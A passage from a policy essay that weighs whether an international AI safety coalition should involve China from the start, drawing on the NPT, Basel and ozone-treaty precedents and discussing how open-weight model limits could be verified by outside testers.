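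But waiting for China before doing anything would also cause delays. A small group could start on tests and incident reports immediately without China and share the results with it later. The case for involving China early is much stronger for limits on open-weight models, because Chinese developers could catch up before negotiators had agreed on an agenda. Those limits need talks with Beijing from the beginning, even if the coalition's other work does not.

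Another worry is that China would reject rules it had not helped to write. The precedents are mixed. China objected to the NPT for two decades, but it adopted much of the Basel standard before it had a seat on the committee. It joined the ozone treaty after the members had rewritten it to meet China's main demand. A coalition that wanted China to join later would therefore have a better chance if it kept its early rules technical and was willing to reopen them. China could adopt a rule about testing models for hacking ability much more easily than Amodei's condition that members reject AI-powered repression.

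Reopening the rules could also encourage China to hold out for better terms, which it got from the ozone treaty by staying out. Members might respond by keeping their first version weak so that they had something to offer later, which would leave everyone less safe in the meantime.

AI is also harder to observe than chemicals or reactors. Air samples helped expose illegal CFC-11 production in China after emissions rose by 13,000 tonnes a year, according to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*. But air samples can't show what a company is training in a data center. Checking compliance on AI will probably require international cooperation, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) argues. A coalition without China would have no access to Chinese chip factories.

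Open-weight models are an important exception, because anyone can download and test them. If China promised to keep its companies from publishing models above a certain level of hacking ability, British testers could find a violation within days without visiting a Chinese laboratory. By then it would be too late to recall the model, but the other members could still suspend China's benefits. Testers could not find a violation this way if a Chinese or American company kept a dangerous model for its own use.
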